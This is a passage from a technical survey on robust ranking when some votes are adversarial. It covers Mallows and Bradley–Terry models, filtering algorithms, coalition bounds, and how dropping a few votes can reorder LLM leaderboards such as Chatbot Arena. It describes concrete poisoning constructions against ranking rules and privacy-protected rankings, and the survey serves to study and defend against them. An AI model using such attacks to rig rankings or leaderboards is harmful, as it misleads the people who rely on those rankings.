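The upper bound has a short proof. When a ballot is drawn from the model centred on π*, only the pairs that the two centres order differently can favour one centre over the other. If two items are k places apart in π*, the probability that the ballot orders them as π* does exceeds one half by at most a constant times k(1 − φ). The evidence for π* therefore depends on the sum of these gaps k, which is always half the squared distance between the position vectors. For example, ABCD and DABC disagree on three pairs with gaps of 3, 2 and 1, which sum to 6, and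 the squared distance is 12. Each extra disagreement changes the log-likelihood by log φ, which is close to −(1 − φ) when φ is near 1, so the expected log-likelihood ratio is of order (1 − φ)²‖v(π*) − v(σ*)‖². Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by the square root of half this expectation, which gives an upper bound of 2(1 − φ)‖v(π*) − v(σ*)‖. The lower bound takes more work, because Liu and Moitra must also show that the log-likelihood ratio is rarely far from its mean.

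This result implies that no estimator can avoid an error of order ε/(1 − φ) when there are centres that far apart, because an adversary who controls a fraction ε of the ballots can make one model look like any other within ε of it. Liu and Moitra also prove that measuring error by Euclidean distance is enough to get the best possible guarantee for any other distance, up to logarithmic factors.

### When majorities are enough

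Pairs of neighbouring items in the central ranking are the hardest to put in order. A fraction 1/(1 + φ) of honest voters order such a pair correctly, so an adversary who chooses which ballots to replace must replace a fraction (1 − φ)/(2(1 + φ)) of them to produce a tie.

| φ | Typical displacement of an item, 1/(1 − φ) | Honest voters who order two neighbours correctly | Poisoned fraction that ties them |
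|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 places | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.9 | 10 places | 52.6% | 2.6% |
| 0.98 | 50 places | 50.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 100 places | 50.3% | 0.3% |

Below this fraction, and with enough voters, majority preferences, Kemeny and Copeland all give the exact centre. Liu and Moitra call this regime trivial and describe it by the condition 1 − φ > ε, which is right only up to a constant factor. At φ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, for example, the condition holds, but the adversary can still reverse neighbouring items. A more elaborate method is useful only when honest ballots are widely scattered. At ε = 0.01, φ must exceed 0.96, which puts a typical item about 25 places from its true position, and few elections have that many candidates.

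One reason Liu and Moitra give for seeking a new estimator is that a single outlier can usually corrupt maximum likelihood badly. This is true of the mean, which is the maximum likelihood estimate for normal data, but the Kemeny ranking is more resistant because it depends on pairwise majorities. A single ballot changes each pairwise share by at most 1/N, so it matters only where some majority is already within a vote or so of a tie. With φ = 0.6 and a large electorate, a single voter has practically no chance of changing the Kemeny ranking.

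### Attacks that grow with the number of items

The case against Kemeny is stronger when the list is long. Suppose a very large electorate ranks 1,000 items with φ = 0.98, and an adversary replaces a random 2% of the ballots with the central ranking after swapping every successive pair (BADCFE...). The share of ballots that order A and B correctly falls from 50.5% to 49.5%, and the same happens to the other 499 swapped pairs. All other majorities are unchanged, so Kemeny and Copeland both return the adversary's ranking. Its Euclidean distance from the true ranking is √1,000, or about 32 (√m for m items), while the unavoidable error ε/(1 − φ) is of order 1. The normalised Kendall tau distance is only 0.001, so the damage may not matter to someone who cares about the broad order.

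Borda withstands this attack because the average ranks of neighbouring items are at least half a place apart, and the planted ballots change those gaps by only a few hundredths of a place. The adversary does more damage by planting ballots that list all the even-numbered items first and the odd-numbered ones last, with each group in its central order. These ballots put B 500 places above A, so if they make up 2% of the total, they shift the gap between the two items' average ranks by about 10 places. Most items then move about five places in the Borda ranking, and the total error exceeds 150.

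These ballots are easy to detect as a group. They lie about 7,900 from the honest average along the direction that separates odd items from even ones. They add about 1.2 million to a variance that would otherwise be below 10,000, so the spectral filter used for numerical data would remove them.

The filter can do this because it uses whole ballots. Liu and Moitra prove that if each voter reveals only the order of a fixed number K of items, no estimator can guarantee an error below order ε√m in total variation distance, as long as √m is at most K/ε. Their proof uses the same two centres, ABCDEF and BADCFE, with φ = 1 − ε/(2K). The two models are within ε of each other on any K items, but their differences add up over the full list.

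### Refining the centre and the covariance together

To reach an error of order ε instead of √ε, the filter needs the covariance of honest position vectors, not just an upper bound on it. This covariance is hard to obtain in a Mallows model. An item that moves up pushes others down, so ranks depend on one another, and the pattern of dependence varies with the unknown centre.

A standard way to draw a Mallows ballot is to add the items one at a time in central order. Each new item starts at the bottom and moves up k places with probability proportional to φᵏ, independently of the earlier moves. In a long list, k has mean φ/(1 − φ) and variance φ/(1 − φ)².

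Liu and Moitra use this to write an item's rank on a ballot as

central rank − (earlier items placed below it) + (later items placed above it),

where "earlier" and "later" refer to the central order. If the centre is ABCD and the ballot is BDAC, the rank of D is 4 − 2 + 0 = 2, because A and C come earlier in the centre but lower on the ballot. The first count is the number of places the item moved up when it joined the ballot. These counts are therefore independent across items, with a known variance. Building the ballot from the bottom up shows the same for the second count.

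Computing either count requires the centre, so the algorithm starts from a rough guess:

1. Estimate the mean position vector with a filter that needs only an upper limit on the variance, and sort it. The error of the resulting ranking is of order √ε/(1 − φ).
2. Compute both counts for every item on every ballot, using the current estimate in place of the true centre.
3. Apply a more precise filter to each set of counts, combine the two results into a new mean position vector, and sort it.
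4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10 log(1/ε) times.

Using the wrong centre in step 2 makes some counts depend on each other. But a nearby centre reverses only pairs that are close together, so the dependence is confined to nearby items. Relative to the known variance, the error in the covariance is at most proportional to the error in the centre times 1 − φ. If the current centre has an error of e/(1 − φ), the next has an error of at most

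C · (√(εe) + ε log(1/ε)) / (1 − φ)

for some constant C. With ε = 0.0001 and C = 1, e falls from 0.01 to 0.0019, then to 0.0014 and 0.0013, where it levels off.

Items near the top or bottom of the list have less room to move, so their counts vary less than the formula predicts. The algorithm corrects for this by adding dummy items to both ends of every ballot. For ten items with φ = 0.9 and ε = 1%, the published formula requires about 69,000 dummies at each end. Because φ is also unknown, the algorithm tries values spaced ε/m² apart, which is about 10,000 values in this case, and then uses a statistical test to pick one of the resulting models. The algorithm runs in polynomial time but is impractical as written.

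### The guarantee and its constants

Liu and Moitra's main theorem assumes strong contamination with ε below 0.1, and a number of ballots of order (m/ε)² times a power of log(m/ε). With probability at least 1 − (ε/m)⁸, the Euclidean error of the estimated centre is then at most a constant times

ε log(1/ε) / (1 − φ).

The factor 1/(1 − φ) is the typical displacement of an item on an honest ballot, and ε log(1/ε) is the fraction of that displacement the adversary can turn into error. Apart from the logarithm, their product matches the unavoidable error. The number of items affects how many ballots the algorithm needs but not the final error. The algorithm also estimates φ to within order ε/√m.

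In the example with 1,000 items, the expression equals 3.9, the error if about 15 items were each one place off. The attacks caused an error of 32 for Kemeny and over 150 for Borda. But the proven bound is the expression multiplied by (10C)², where C is an unspecified large constant. Even with C = 1, the bound would be 391, and it would be smaller than Kemeny's √m error only for lists of more than 150,000 items. Liu and Moitra chose their constants for convenience, so the algorithm may perform much better, but they report no experiments. The stated condition ε < 0.1 is also too weak, because the refinement needs a starting error below 1/(10(1 − φ)), which limits ε to 1% even if C is 1.

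The required sample size is another obstacle. Without the logarithmic factors, (m/ε)² is one million ballots for ten items at ε = 1%, and 2.5 billion for the 1,000 items at ε = 2%.

### Coalitions of strategic voters

A voting rule is strategy-proof if no voter can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved that if at least three candidates can win, the only strategy-proof rules are dictatorships, in which one voter always decides. Under the Borda rule, for example, a voter can sometimes get a result they prefer by ranking a strong rival of their favorite lower than they really would.

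The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers every possible set of preferences. Liu and Moitra assume instead that honest preferences follow a Mallows model and that c of the N voters collude, with c at most 0.1N. Up to constants and logarithms, the distance from their algorithm's result to the true centre is then at most

[(c/N) log(N/c) + m/√N] / (1 − φ).

The first term is the coalition's influence, which shrinks almost in inverse proportion to the number of voters. The second is sampling error, which remains even if nobody colludes.

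With one million voters, ten candidates, φ = 0.9 and 10,000 colluders, the expression is about 0.56. Two different rankings are at least √2 apart, so if the hidden constants were 1, the coalition could not change the result. But simple majorities already give that protection, since they withstand about 26,000 colluders here. With 1,000 voters and 10 colluders, the expression is 3.6, of which 3.2 is sampling error, so it does not rule out a wrong ranking even without a coalition.

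Even a small bound may not deter a coalition that cares only about the winner, because swapping the top two candidates moves the ranking by only √2. The model also treats honest disagreement as noise around a shared ranking, which suits estimates of a fact better than elections between parties.

An earlier result seems to imply that coalitions have far more power. In *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012) studied elections with a fixed number of candidates and N independent random votes. For almost all common voting rules, a coalition much smaller than √N (1,000 for one million voters) can almost never change the winner, while one much larger than √N can almost always elect anyone. Between these extremes, the probability that a coalition can change the winner rises smoothly with its size.

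The two results concern different electorates. Mossel and colleagues assume that every candidate keeps some minimum chance of winning however large the electorate grows, so leads arise by chance and are of order √N. In a Mallows model with a fixed φ below 1, the lead grows in proportion to N. At φ = 0.9, the first candidate beats the second by about 53,000 votes per million, so a coalition must be of comparable size to reverse the result. *The Impact of a Coalition* (2022) cites a theorem by Xia that covers both cases. For a large class of influence problems with independent, identically distributed votes, the number of voters needed is almost always zero, of order √N, or of order N, unless no number is enough.

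### When honest votes do not follow the model

The algorithm's formula for the variance of honest ballots is specific to the Mallows model with Kendall tau distance. Alimohammadi and Asgari (2025), in *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics*, fitted a version in which an item that moves r places adds r^α to the distance. They estimated α ≈ 1.09 for American college basketball rankings and 0.44 for football rankings, and the lower value makes large upsets relatively more likely. They prove that, on clean data, minimising the total distance with any positive α leads to the true centre as the data grow. A filter lacks this guarantee. It removes ballots based on how much they vary, so it may remove honest ones if they vary more than the formula predicts.

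*Modal Ranking* shows that, within a large family of voting rules, only the rule that picks the most common ballot recovers the truth for every distance metric, provided rankings closer to the truth are more probable. But this rule is very easy to poison. With ten items and φ = 0.9, only about one honest voter in 400,000 submits the exact central ranking, so 20 identical planted ballots would almost certainly win an election with a million voters. *Voting Rules as Error-Correcting Codes* (Procaccia et al., 2015) derives worst-case bounds on the error of the result from the average accuracy of the votes, without a probability model.

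Honest voters may also belong to factions with different centres, which researchers model as a mixture of Mallows models. Algorithms can learn such mixtures from clean data, but an adversary can draw planted ballots from another Mallows model, making them indistinguishable from an honest faction. *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups* (2024) addresses this problem for numerical vectors. When outliers can outnumber the smallest group, they can imitate additional groups, so an algorithm that must find every real centre has to return some false ones too. The paper's algorithm keeps the number of extra centres small.

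Liu and Moitra left efficient robust learning of other ranking models as an open problem, including the Plackett–Luce model, in which each item has a weight and voters draw the next item on the ballot with probability proportional to its weight. *Fast and Robust Rank Aggregation against Model Misspecification* (2019) had already adapted this model to imperfect data by treating the observed rankings as altered versions of hidden ones that do follow it. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) trained language models on rankings of their answers with a Plackett–Luce loss that allows for errors in the rankings, using total variation budgets of 0.05 and 0.10. This protects the training objective against bad labels, a different goal from recovering the items' true weights.

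## Ranking from pairwise comparisons when some voters are malicious

Few people could rank hundreds of items, but almost anyone can say which of two they prefer. Sports statisticians, online shops and developers of language models therefore collect pairwise comparisons, and the usual way to turn them into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model. Each item i has a positive score wᵢ, and i beats j with probability

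wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ).

If A, B and C have scores of 3, 2 and 1, then A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 67% of the time and A beats C 75% of the time. Doubling every score changes none of these probabilities, so researchers usually scale the scores to add up to 1. Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952. The model cannot represent cyclic preferences, such as those among rock, paper and scissors (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*).

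Datasets rarely cover every pair. The comparison graph has a node for each item and an edge for each pair that someone compared. If the graph is disconnected, the data can't show how scores in one part compare with those in another. Even in a connected graph, an item that wins all its comparisons has an infinite maximum likelihood score, and a single vote against it can make that score finite. Ford showed in 1957 that all the scores are finite exactly when, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other.

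### Scores from a random walk

Rank Centrality, a method by Negahban, Oh and Shah, computes the scores from a random walk on the comparison graph. At each step, the walker picks one of the current item's rivals at random and moves to it with a probability equal to the share of their comparisons that the rival won. If the current item has fewer rivals than the item with the most, the walker also stays put for a corresponding share of the steps. The scores are the walk's stationary distribution, which is the share of time the walker spends on each item in the long run.

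This recovers the Bradley–Terry scores because, if the walker spends time on each item in proportion to its score, the flow from i to j equals the flow from j to i. Both are proportional to wᵢ · wⱼ/(wᵢ + wⱼ). With scores of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, the walker spends 50% of the time on A, 33% on B and 17% on C.

Now suppose that 20% of the voters always choose the weaker item. A then beats B only 48% of the time, B beats C 53% of the time and A beats C 60% of the time. The walker spends 36.7% of the time on A, 35.7% on B and 27.6% on C. A still ranks first despite losing to B, because it beats C more often than B does. The relative error, the length of the difference between the estimated and true score vectors divided by the length of the true one, is 28%.

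A malicious vote can have more effect than an honest one because honest voters are noisy. If 100 honest voters split about 60 to 40 in favor of A over B, A leads by about 20 votes, and 20 malicious voters can cancel that lead by all voting for B.

### Corrupted comparisons, pairs and voters

In pairwise data, a poisoned fraction of 10% can refer to voters, pairs or individual comparisons. Suppose 100 voters each compare all 45 pairs of ten items, which gives 4,500 comparisons. An adversary who controls ten voters can shift the vote share on every pair, but by at most ten percentage points. An adversary who controls 10% of the pairs can set the vote shares of four pairs to anything, but cannot change the other 41. An adversary who can alter any 450 comparisons can choose either kind of attack.

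The defender also has different evidence in the two cases. Each malicious voter gives 45 answers, which the defender can compare with other voters' answers to the same questions. If all the votes on a pair are false, comparing voters doesn't help, and the defender must check the pair against the rest of the graph.

### Filtering voters

*Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) studies malicious voters, whom it calls Byzantine, the computing term for participants who may behave arbitrarily. These voters know the true scores, the honest votes and the algorithm, and they can coordinate. The comparison graph is random, and the algorithm must assign pairs to voters in advance. Voters give the same answer if asked the same question again, so repeating questions does not help.

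They prove that Rank Centrality fails against voters who always choose the weaker item. In their hard case, half of the items have b times the score of the other half. The relative error then has a lower bound proportional to the share of malicious voters, and this bound does not shrink to zero as the numbers of items and votes grow. The bound is only about 0.04% when b = 2 and 10% of voters are malicious, but the errors in their experiments are far larger.

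Their algorithm, Byzantine Spectral Ranking, filters the votes on each item before running Rank Centrality:

1. Choose k voters at random and ask each of them to compare the item with all d of its rivals in the graph.
2. Give each rival a plus or minus sign, add up each voter's answers with those signs, and find the median of the sums.
3. Flag the voters whose sums are far from the median. If there are more of them than a set limit, discard their votes on this item.
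4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every possible choice of signs.

The signs help detect malicious voters whose answers look normal in total. For example, a malicious voter could let an item beat its two strongest rivals and lose to its two weakest. Two wins out of four is unremarkable, but with plus signs for the strong rivals and minus signs for the weak ones, that voter's sum is extreme. The median is a safe reference point because most voters are honest. The limit in step 3, roughly eight times the largest number of rivals any item has, protects honest voters who happen to give unusual answers.

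Like the spectral filter for numerical data, this algorithm looks for points that together distort the estimate, and does not try to identify every malicious voter. Datar and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a malicious voter who does little harm on one item may still cast useful votes on others.

The guarantee holds if the malicious share is at most (1 − s)/2 for some margin s > 0, and if at least 18d_max/s² voters compare each pair. With high probability, the relative error is then at most

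480 b^(5/2) · max(d_max/k, √(log k / d_min)),

where b is the ratio of the highest score to the lowest, and d_max and d_min are the largest and smallest numbers of rivals. The first term comes from extreme voters who are too few to exceed the limit, and the second from malicious voters who keep their sums within the normal range. Without malicious voters, Rank Centrality becomes more accurate as more people vote on each pair. The second term does not fall with more votes per pair, so the bound improves only if each item also faces more rivals.

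Trying every choice of signs for an item with d rivals means checking 2^d patterns. This is polynomial in the number of items n when d is proportional to log n, but the exponent is at least six under the theorem's assumptions. A faster variant divides each item's rivals into groups of about log₂ n and filters each group separately. Each group has about n patterns, and the total running time is of order n². In an experiment with 200 items and about 106 rivals each, the variant checks about 200 patterns per group instead of 2¹⁰⁶ per item.

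The guarantee for the fast variant is purely asymptotic. Even if all items have the same true score, its error bound falls below 1 only when n has about 1.5 million digits. An algorithm that ignores the votes and gives every item the same score already has an error below 1.

### The limit of one half

Datar and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can succeed for all scores if at least half of the voters are malicious. Suppose half of the voters answer according to one set of scores and half according to a very different set. The votes look the same whichever half is honest. An algorithm that was right more than half of the time in each case would therefore sometimes have to return scores close to both sets, which is impossible.

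The same kind of argument shows that translation-equivariant estimators have a breakdown point of at most one half. Here, the argument requires the algorithm to work for all scores instead of assuming equivariance.

### Experiments with four voting strategies

Datar and colleagues calculate that the filter's thresholds are too cautious to remove any voters when there are fewer than about 10²¹ items to rank. They therefore used stricter thresholds in their experiments, although the theorem does not cover these. They simulated 200 items with scores between 1 and 100 and had 100 voters compare each pair in the graph. The table shows the results when 30% of the voters were malicious. The Kendall tau correlation measures how well the estimated order matches the true one. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

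| Strategy of malicious voters | Error, Rank Centrality | Error, fast filter | Correlation, Rank Centrality | Correlation, fast filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the weaker item | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| All follow the same random order | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Decide as an honest voter would, then give the opposite answer | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| On each pair, either vote honestly or choose the weaker item, at random | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

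Malicious voters did the most damage to Rank Centrality by always choosing the weaker item, but this strategy was easy to detect. They did more damage to the filter by all following the same random order, plausibly because the resulting answers are less extreme. When 20% of voters were malicious and used this second strategy, the filter's error fell from 0.133 with 50 items to 0.094 with 250, while Rank Centrality's stayed at 0.27.

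The results on real data were mixed. Datar and colleagues took 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, treated the Rank Centrality scores of the original data as the truth, and replaced some of the voters. With 20% of voters reversing the true order, the filter reduced the error from 0.37 to 0.17. With 20% following a random order, the filter did slightly worse than Rank Centrality, with an error of 0.27 against 0.24.

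### When all the votes on a pair are false

In *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (2020), Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues give the adversary control of whole pairs. The adversary sees all the data and the true scores, and can change the results for some pairs, delete pairs or invent new ones. To separate the effect of poisoning from sampling error, they assume in their first theorem that the results for uncorrupted pairs match the Bradley–Terry probabilities exactly.

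Their example has five items, A to E, with scores of 7, 14, 14, 14 and 21. The graph contains seven pairs, three of which (A–C, A–D and B–D) connect A or B to the other items. The adversary changes only the comparisons for these three pairs, so that they match scores of 14, 28, 8, 8 and 12. The other four pairs fit the new scores perfectly because the ratio of A to B and the ratios among C, D and E are unchanged. A rises from last place to second, B takes first place from E, and the data contain no contradiction that would reveal the attack.

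A cut divides the items into two groups, and a pair crosses it if it has one item in each group. By the theorem, the true scores are identifiable if and only if every cut has more honest pairs than corrupted pairs crossing it. To see why this is enough, take any rival set of scores and put the items with the largest ratio of rival score to true score in one group. Every honest pair that crosses this cut conflicts with the rival scores, which give its two items a different ratio. If most of the crossing pairs are honest, the rival scores therefore match only a minority of them, whereas the true scores match a majority across every cut. In the five-item example, changing two of the three crossing pairs would break the condition.

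The weak points are therefore where few comparisons connect two large groups. Fang and colleagues show that a tennis dataset forms clusters over time because players from different eras seldom meet. Agarwal and colleagues found two real datasets, one of them from YouTube, in which corrupting a single pair can make the true scores unidentifiable.

A random graph has no such bottlenecks. If the adversary may corrupt at most a fraction γ of each item's pairs, then with high probability the scores are identifiable when γ is slightly below 1/4, and some attack defeats every method when γ is slightly above 1/4. In this attack, the adversary divides the items into two equal groups and corrupts half of the pairs that cross between them. About half of each item's pairs cross, so the attack corrupts about a quarter of each item's pairs.

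The limit per item is essential. With 100 items and all 4,950 pairs compared, an adversary free to choose any pairs could make one item's score unidentifiable by corrupting 50 of its 99 pairs, which is only 1% of the data.

### Finding corrupted pairs through cycles

Agarwal and colleagues use cycles in the comparison graph to find the true scores quickly, which the theorem does not show how to do. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that i beats j are wᵢ/wⱼ, so the odds multiply to 1 around any cycle. If A, B and C have scores of 3, 2 and 1, the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are 3/2, 2 and 1/3. If an adversary changes the first to 1/3, the product falls to 2/9. At least one of the three pairs must then be corrupt, but the product does not identify which.

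The algorithm uses a linear program to give every pair a suspicion value between 0 and 1. The program minimizes the sum of all the values under two constraints. The values in each short inconsistent cycle must add up to at least 1, and the total for the pairs that include any one item must stay small. The algorithm then deletes the most suspicious pairs and estimates the scores from the rest with a faster method related to Rank Centrality.

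Its proven tolerance is much lower than one quarter. In a graph where each item has d rivals on average, the corrupted fraction of each item's pairs may be at most

log d / (125 log n).

With 1,000 items and every pair compared, the guarantee allows each item up to seven corrupted pairs out of 999. If each item is compared with only 20 others, the limit is 0.35% of its pairs, which is less than one pair, so the guarantee covers no corruption. Below the limit, the error shrinks as the number of votes per pair grows, at the same rate as the best known bounds for clean data.

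The algorithm did better in experiments than in theory. Agarwal and colleagues used 50 items, each compared with about eight others. For each item in one half, they corrupted between 5% and 25% of its pairs, using the same kind of attack as in the five-item example. The error of two standard methods rose steadily with the corruption, while the new algorithm's error stayed level until the corrupted share became too large. The new algorithm also performed well on sushi preferences and Irish election ballots.

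Datar and colleagues compare the two approaches by counting a pair as corrupted if even one malicious voter voted on it. With 100 votes per pair and 1% malicious voters, 63% of pairs count as corrupted, far above one quarter. But this conversion understates the strength of pair filtering, because one false vote in 100 shifts a pair's vote share by at most one percentage point, and the cycle test must already tolerate larger sampling errors.

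### Adversaries who only reverse their votes

Suh, Tan and Zhao (2016), in *Adversarial Top-K Ranking*, consider a weaker adversary. Each comparison is honest with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise it comes from a hostile population that prefers i to j exactly as often as honest voters prefer j to i. If the honest probability that i wins is p, the observed one is

½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

Every probability's distance from one half shrinks by the same factor, so the majority on each pair stays the same when ε is below one half. This explains the third row of the table above, where Rank Centrality's scores were badly wrong but its order was almost right. If ε is known, subtracting ε from the observed share and dividing by 1 − 2ε gives the probability for honest voters.

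The attack therefore raises the cost of finding the K best items but does not prevent it. The number of comparisons needed is proportional to

n log n / ((1 − 2ε)²Δ²),

where Δ is the gap between the scores of items K and K + 1, divided by the highest score. At ε = 25% this is four times the number for clean data, and at 45% it is 100 times. If ε is unknown, Suh and colleagues' method first estimates it, and the factors in their guarantee become 16 and 10,000. They leave open whether a better method could avoid this extra cost. Voters who answer at random do much less harm, since even at 45% they raise the requirement only about 3.3 times.

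At ε = ½, every comparison is a fair coin toss. Above ½, the data become informative again, but recovering the ranking requires knowing that most votes are hostile, because a hostile share of 70% produces the same data as a share of 30% with every score replaced by its reciprocal, which reverses the ranking.

### Recovering a table of preferences

*CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) aims to clean the comparisons of chatbot answers that developers use to train language models. It puts the log-odds of every pair in a table and treats corrupted pairs as errors. Without corruption, the entry for i and j is log wᵢ − log wⱼ, so the table has rank 2, meaning that all its columns are combinations of two columns. If the adversary changes only a few entries in each row, robust principal component analysis can separate the original table from the errors. The Copeland rule then ranks the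 answers.

The paper claims that its method tolerates a number of corrupted pairs per answer that grows in proportion to the number of answers, n. For the Bradley–Terry model, the stated limit is n/(1024μ²), where μ measures how unevenly the table's information is spread over its rows. Since μ is at least 1, the guarantee covers no corrupted pairs when there are fewer than 1,024 answers. The claimed growth also requires μ to stay bounded as n grows, but the paper's formula makes μ at least √(n/2), which keeps the limit below one pair however large n is.

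When some pairs are also missing, the theorem allows each entry to change by only about the smallest gap between two scores divided by n. In simulations with 500 items, the method had a lower error than Rank Centrality, Borda and maximum likelihood, but the adversary changed entries at random. A coordinated attack across a cut would be a harder test.

### Attacks on ranking methods

In *A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method* (2022), Ma, Xu and colleagues design attacks on Rank Centrality and on HodgeRank, which fits scores to the comparisons by least squares. They prove that an adversary with complete information can choose the ranking that either method returns. In their experiments on simulated and real data, the attacks put a chosen item first, and the adversary can carry them out with incomplete information or imperfect feedback. *Sequential Manipulation Against Rank Aggregation* (2024)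 covers step-by-step manipulation.

Privacy protection can reduce the number of fake users an attack needs. Under local differential privacy, each user randomises their answer before sending it, and the collector corrects the totals for the added noise. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* (Zhan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks on rankings of items by how many users hold each one. In its simplest scheme, a user reports their true item with probability p and each other item with probability q, and the collector's correction includes dividing by p − q. Fake users can skip the randomisation, so each one counts as much as 1/(p − q) honest users. With ten items and a privacy parameter of 1, that is about 6.8 honest users.

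An attack on a ranking also differs from an attack on the totals because the adversary gains most by adding fake users where two items are nearly tied, and gains nothing by adding more once the target has overtaken its rival. Zhan and colleagues found that recent defences were highly effective against attacks on the totals but did not protect the rankings well enough.

### Unreliable raters

Much recent work concerns raters who are careless or have different standards, which is an easier problem. In *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, Zhang and Chen (2025) choose the order that agrees best with the raters' orderings, without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. When every rater ranks all the items without ties, this is the Kemeny ranking. They prove that the share of wrongly ordered pairs goes to zero as raters are added, provided that the raters cover the pairs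 well enough and that every rater is more likely to order each pair correctly than incorrectly. A malicious rater violates the last condition. But the true order still has the highest expected agreement if the raters are, on average, more likely to order each pair correctly than incorrectly, so a small hostile minority need not change the result.

Other methods estimate how reliable each rater is. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes several, including CrowdBT, which extends the Bradley–Terry model by giving less weight to inconsistent raters. Coordinated voters could exploit such weights. If honest voters prefer A to B 60% of the time, two of them agree only 52% of the time, while colluders can agree every time and appear more reliable.

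Hostile raters can make scores much less accurate while barely affecting rankings. *STABLEVAL* (2026) simulated annotators labelling the outputs of AI systems to evaluate them, with up to 40% of the annotators adversarial. The scores from majority voting became much less accurate, but all the methods tested still ranked the systems with over 98.8% accuracy. This resembles the case of reversed votes, in which the scores shift but their order stays the same. The result may not hold when annotators target one system.

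An adversary might control both some voters and some pairs, corrupting every answer from those voters and every answer about those pairs. Neither Datar and colleagues' guarantee nor Agarwal and colleagues' covers this case. The voter filter compares voters on the same pair, so it cannot detect a pair on which everyone's answers are false. The cycle test assumes that the pairs the adversary doesn't control are accurate apart from sampling error, but if 10% of the voters are malicious, every pair's vote share can be off by up to ten percentage points. If the test allowed for errors that large, the adversary could make equally large changes to the pairs it controls without being detected.

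## Small sets of votes in language-model leaderboards and preference training

Chatbot Arena is a website where people ask two anonymous language models a question and vote for the better answer. It opened in May 2023, was later renamed LMArena, and is now called Arena. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into a leaderboard. By May 2025 it had collected over 3 million votes on more than 400 models, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025). A high rank brings a developer publicity, so some people have a motive to submit dishonest votes.

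### The influence of one vote on a score gap

The influence function reveals little about the order of a ranking, because the order either stays the same or jumps. The gap between two Bradley–Terry scores, however, changes smoothly as votes gain or lose weight, and the order of the two reverses exactly when the gap passes through zero. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) based a test on this fact in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*.

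They give each vote n a weight wₙ, which is 1 if the vote counts and 0 if they drop it. The fitted scores θ̂(w) maximise the weighted likelihood. Here θ is the logarithm of the positive Bradley–Terry score, so a beats b with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θₐ − θ_b)). Suppose vote n compares a with b. Let yₙ be 1 if a won and 0 if it lost, let pₙ be the fitted probability that a wins, and let xₙ be the vector with 1 for a, −1 for b and 0 for every other model. Then

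∂θ̂/∂wₙ = H⁻¹xₙ(yₙ − pₙ), where H = Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ)xₙxₙᵀ.

The influence of the vote on the gap between models i and j is entry i of this vector minus entry j. The factor yₙ − pₙ measures how surprising the vote was. Its absolute value is 0.5 for any result between equally rated models and 0.95 when a model loses a comparison it is expected to win 95% of the time. The matrix H⁻¹ spreads the effect through the comparison graph and makes it larger for models with few votes.

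If there are only two models and A wins 51 of 100 votes, the gap is ln(51/49) = 0.040 and H is 100 × 0.51 × 0.49, or about 25. Dropping one of A's wins should lower the gap by 0.49/25, about 0.0196, so dropping three should reverse the order and leave a gap of −0.0188. Refitting to the remaining 97 votes, 48 of them for A, gives −0.0206.

For a full leaderboard, Huang and colleagues test whether the set of the top k models can change:

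1. Fit the scores to all the votes. List every pair with one model inside the top k and one outside, starting with the smallest gap.
2. For the first pair, calculate each vote's influence on the gap.
3. Drop the votes that do most to keep the higher model ahead, up to a chosen share of the data.
4. Refit the scores to the remaining votes. If the order of the pair has reversed, stop; otherwise go on to the next pair.

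The test adapts approximate maximum influence perturbation (AMIP), a method that Tamara Broderick and colleagues introduced in 2020 to check whether dropping a little data would change the conclusion of a statistical analysis. It takes under three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes. Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, since 57,477 votes contain about 1.65 billion pairs alone.

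The test uses the approximation only to select candidate votes and then checks them with an exact refit, so every reversal it reports is certain. The influence formula printed in the paper has an extra factor pₙ(1 − pₙ), which would understate the influence of upsets. Such an error could make the search miss a small set of votes, but it couldn't produce a false positive.

Failing to find a reversal is much weaker evidence. The test adds up the influences of single votes, so it can miss votes that matter only as a group. The number of votes it reports is therefore an upper limit on the smallest number that would cause a reversal. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) reports a similar search that had to drop 179 votes to change the top model on WebDev Arena, a leaderboard for building web pages. Huang and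 colleagues needed to drop only 18. The two studies may have treated ties differently, but a tenfold difference is a good reason not to read either number as the exact minimum.

### Results by platform

Huang and colleagues ran the test on seven sets of votes about language models and, for comparison, on basketball and tennis results. In some datasets, the votes came from an AI model instead of people.

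| Dataset | Judges | Comparisons | Dropped to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | people | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | people | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% |
| WebDev Arena | people | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | people | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
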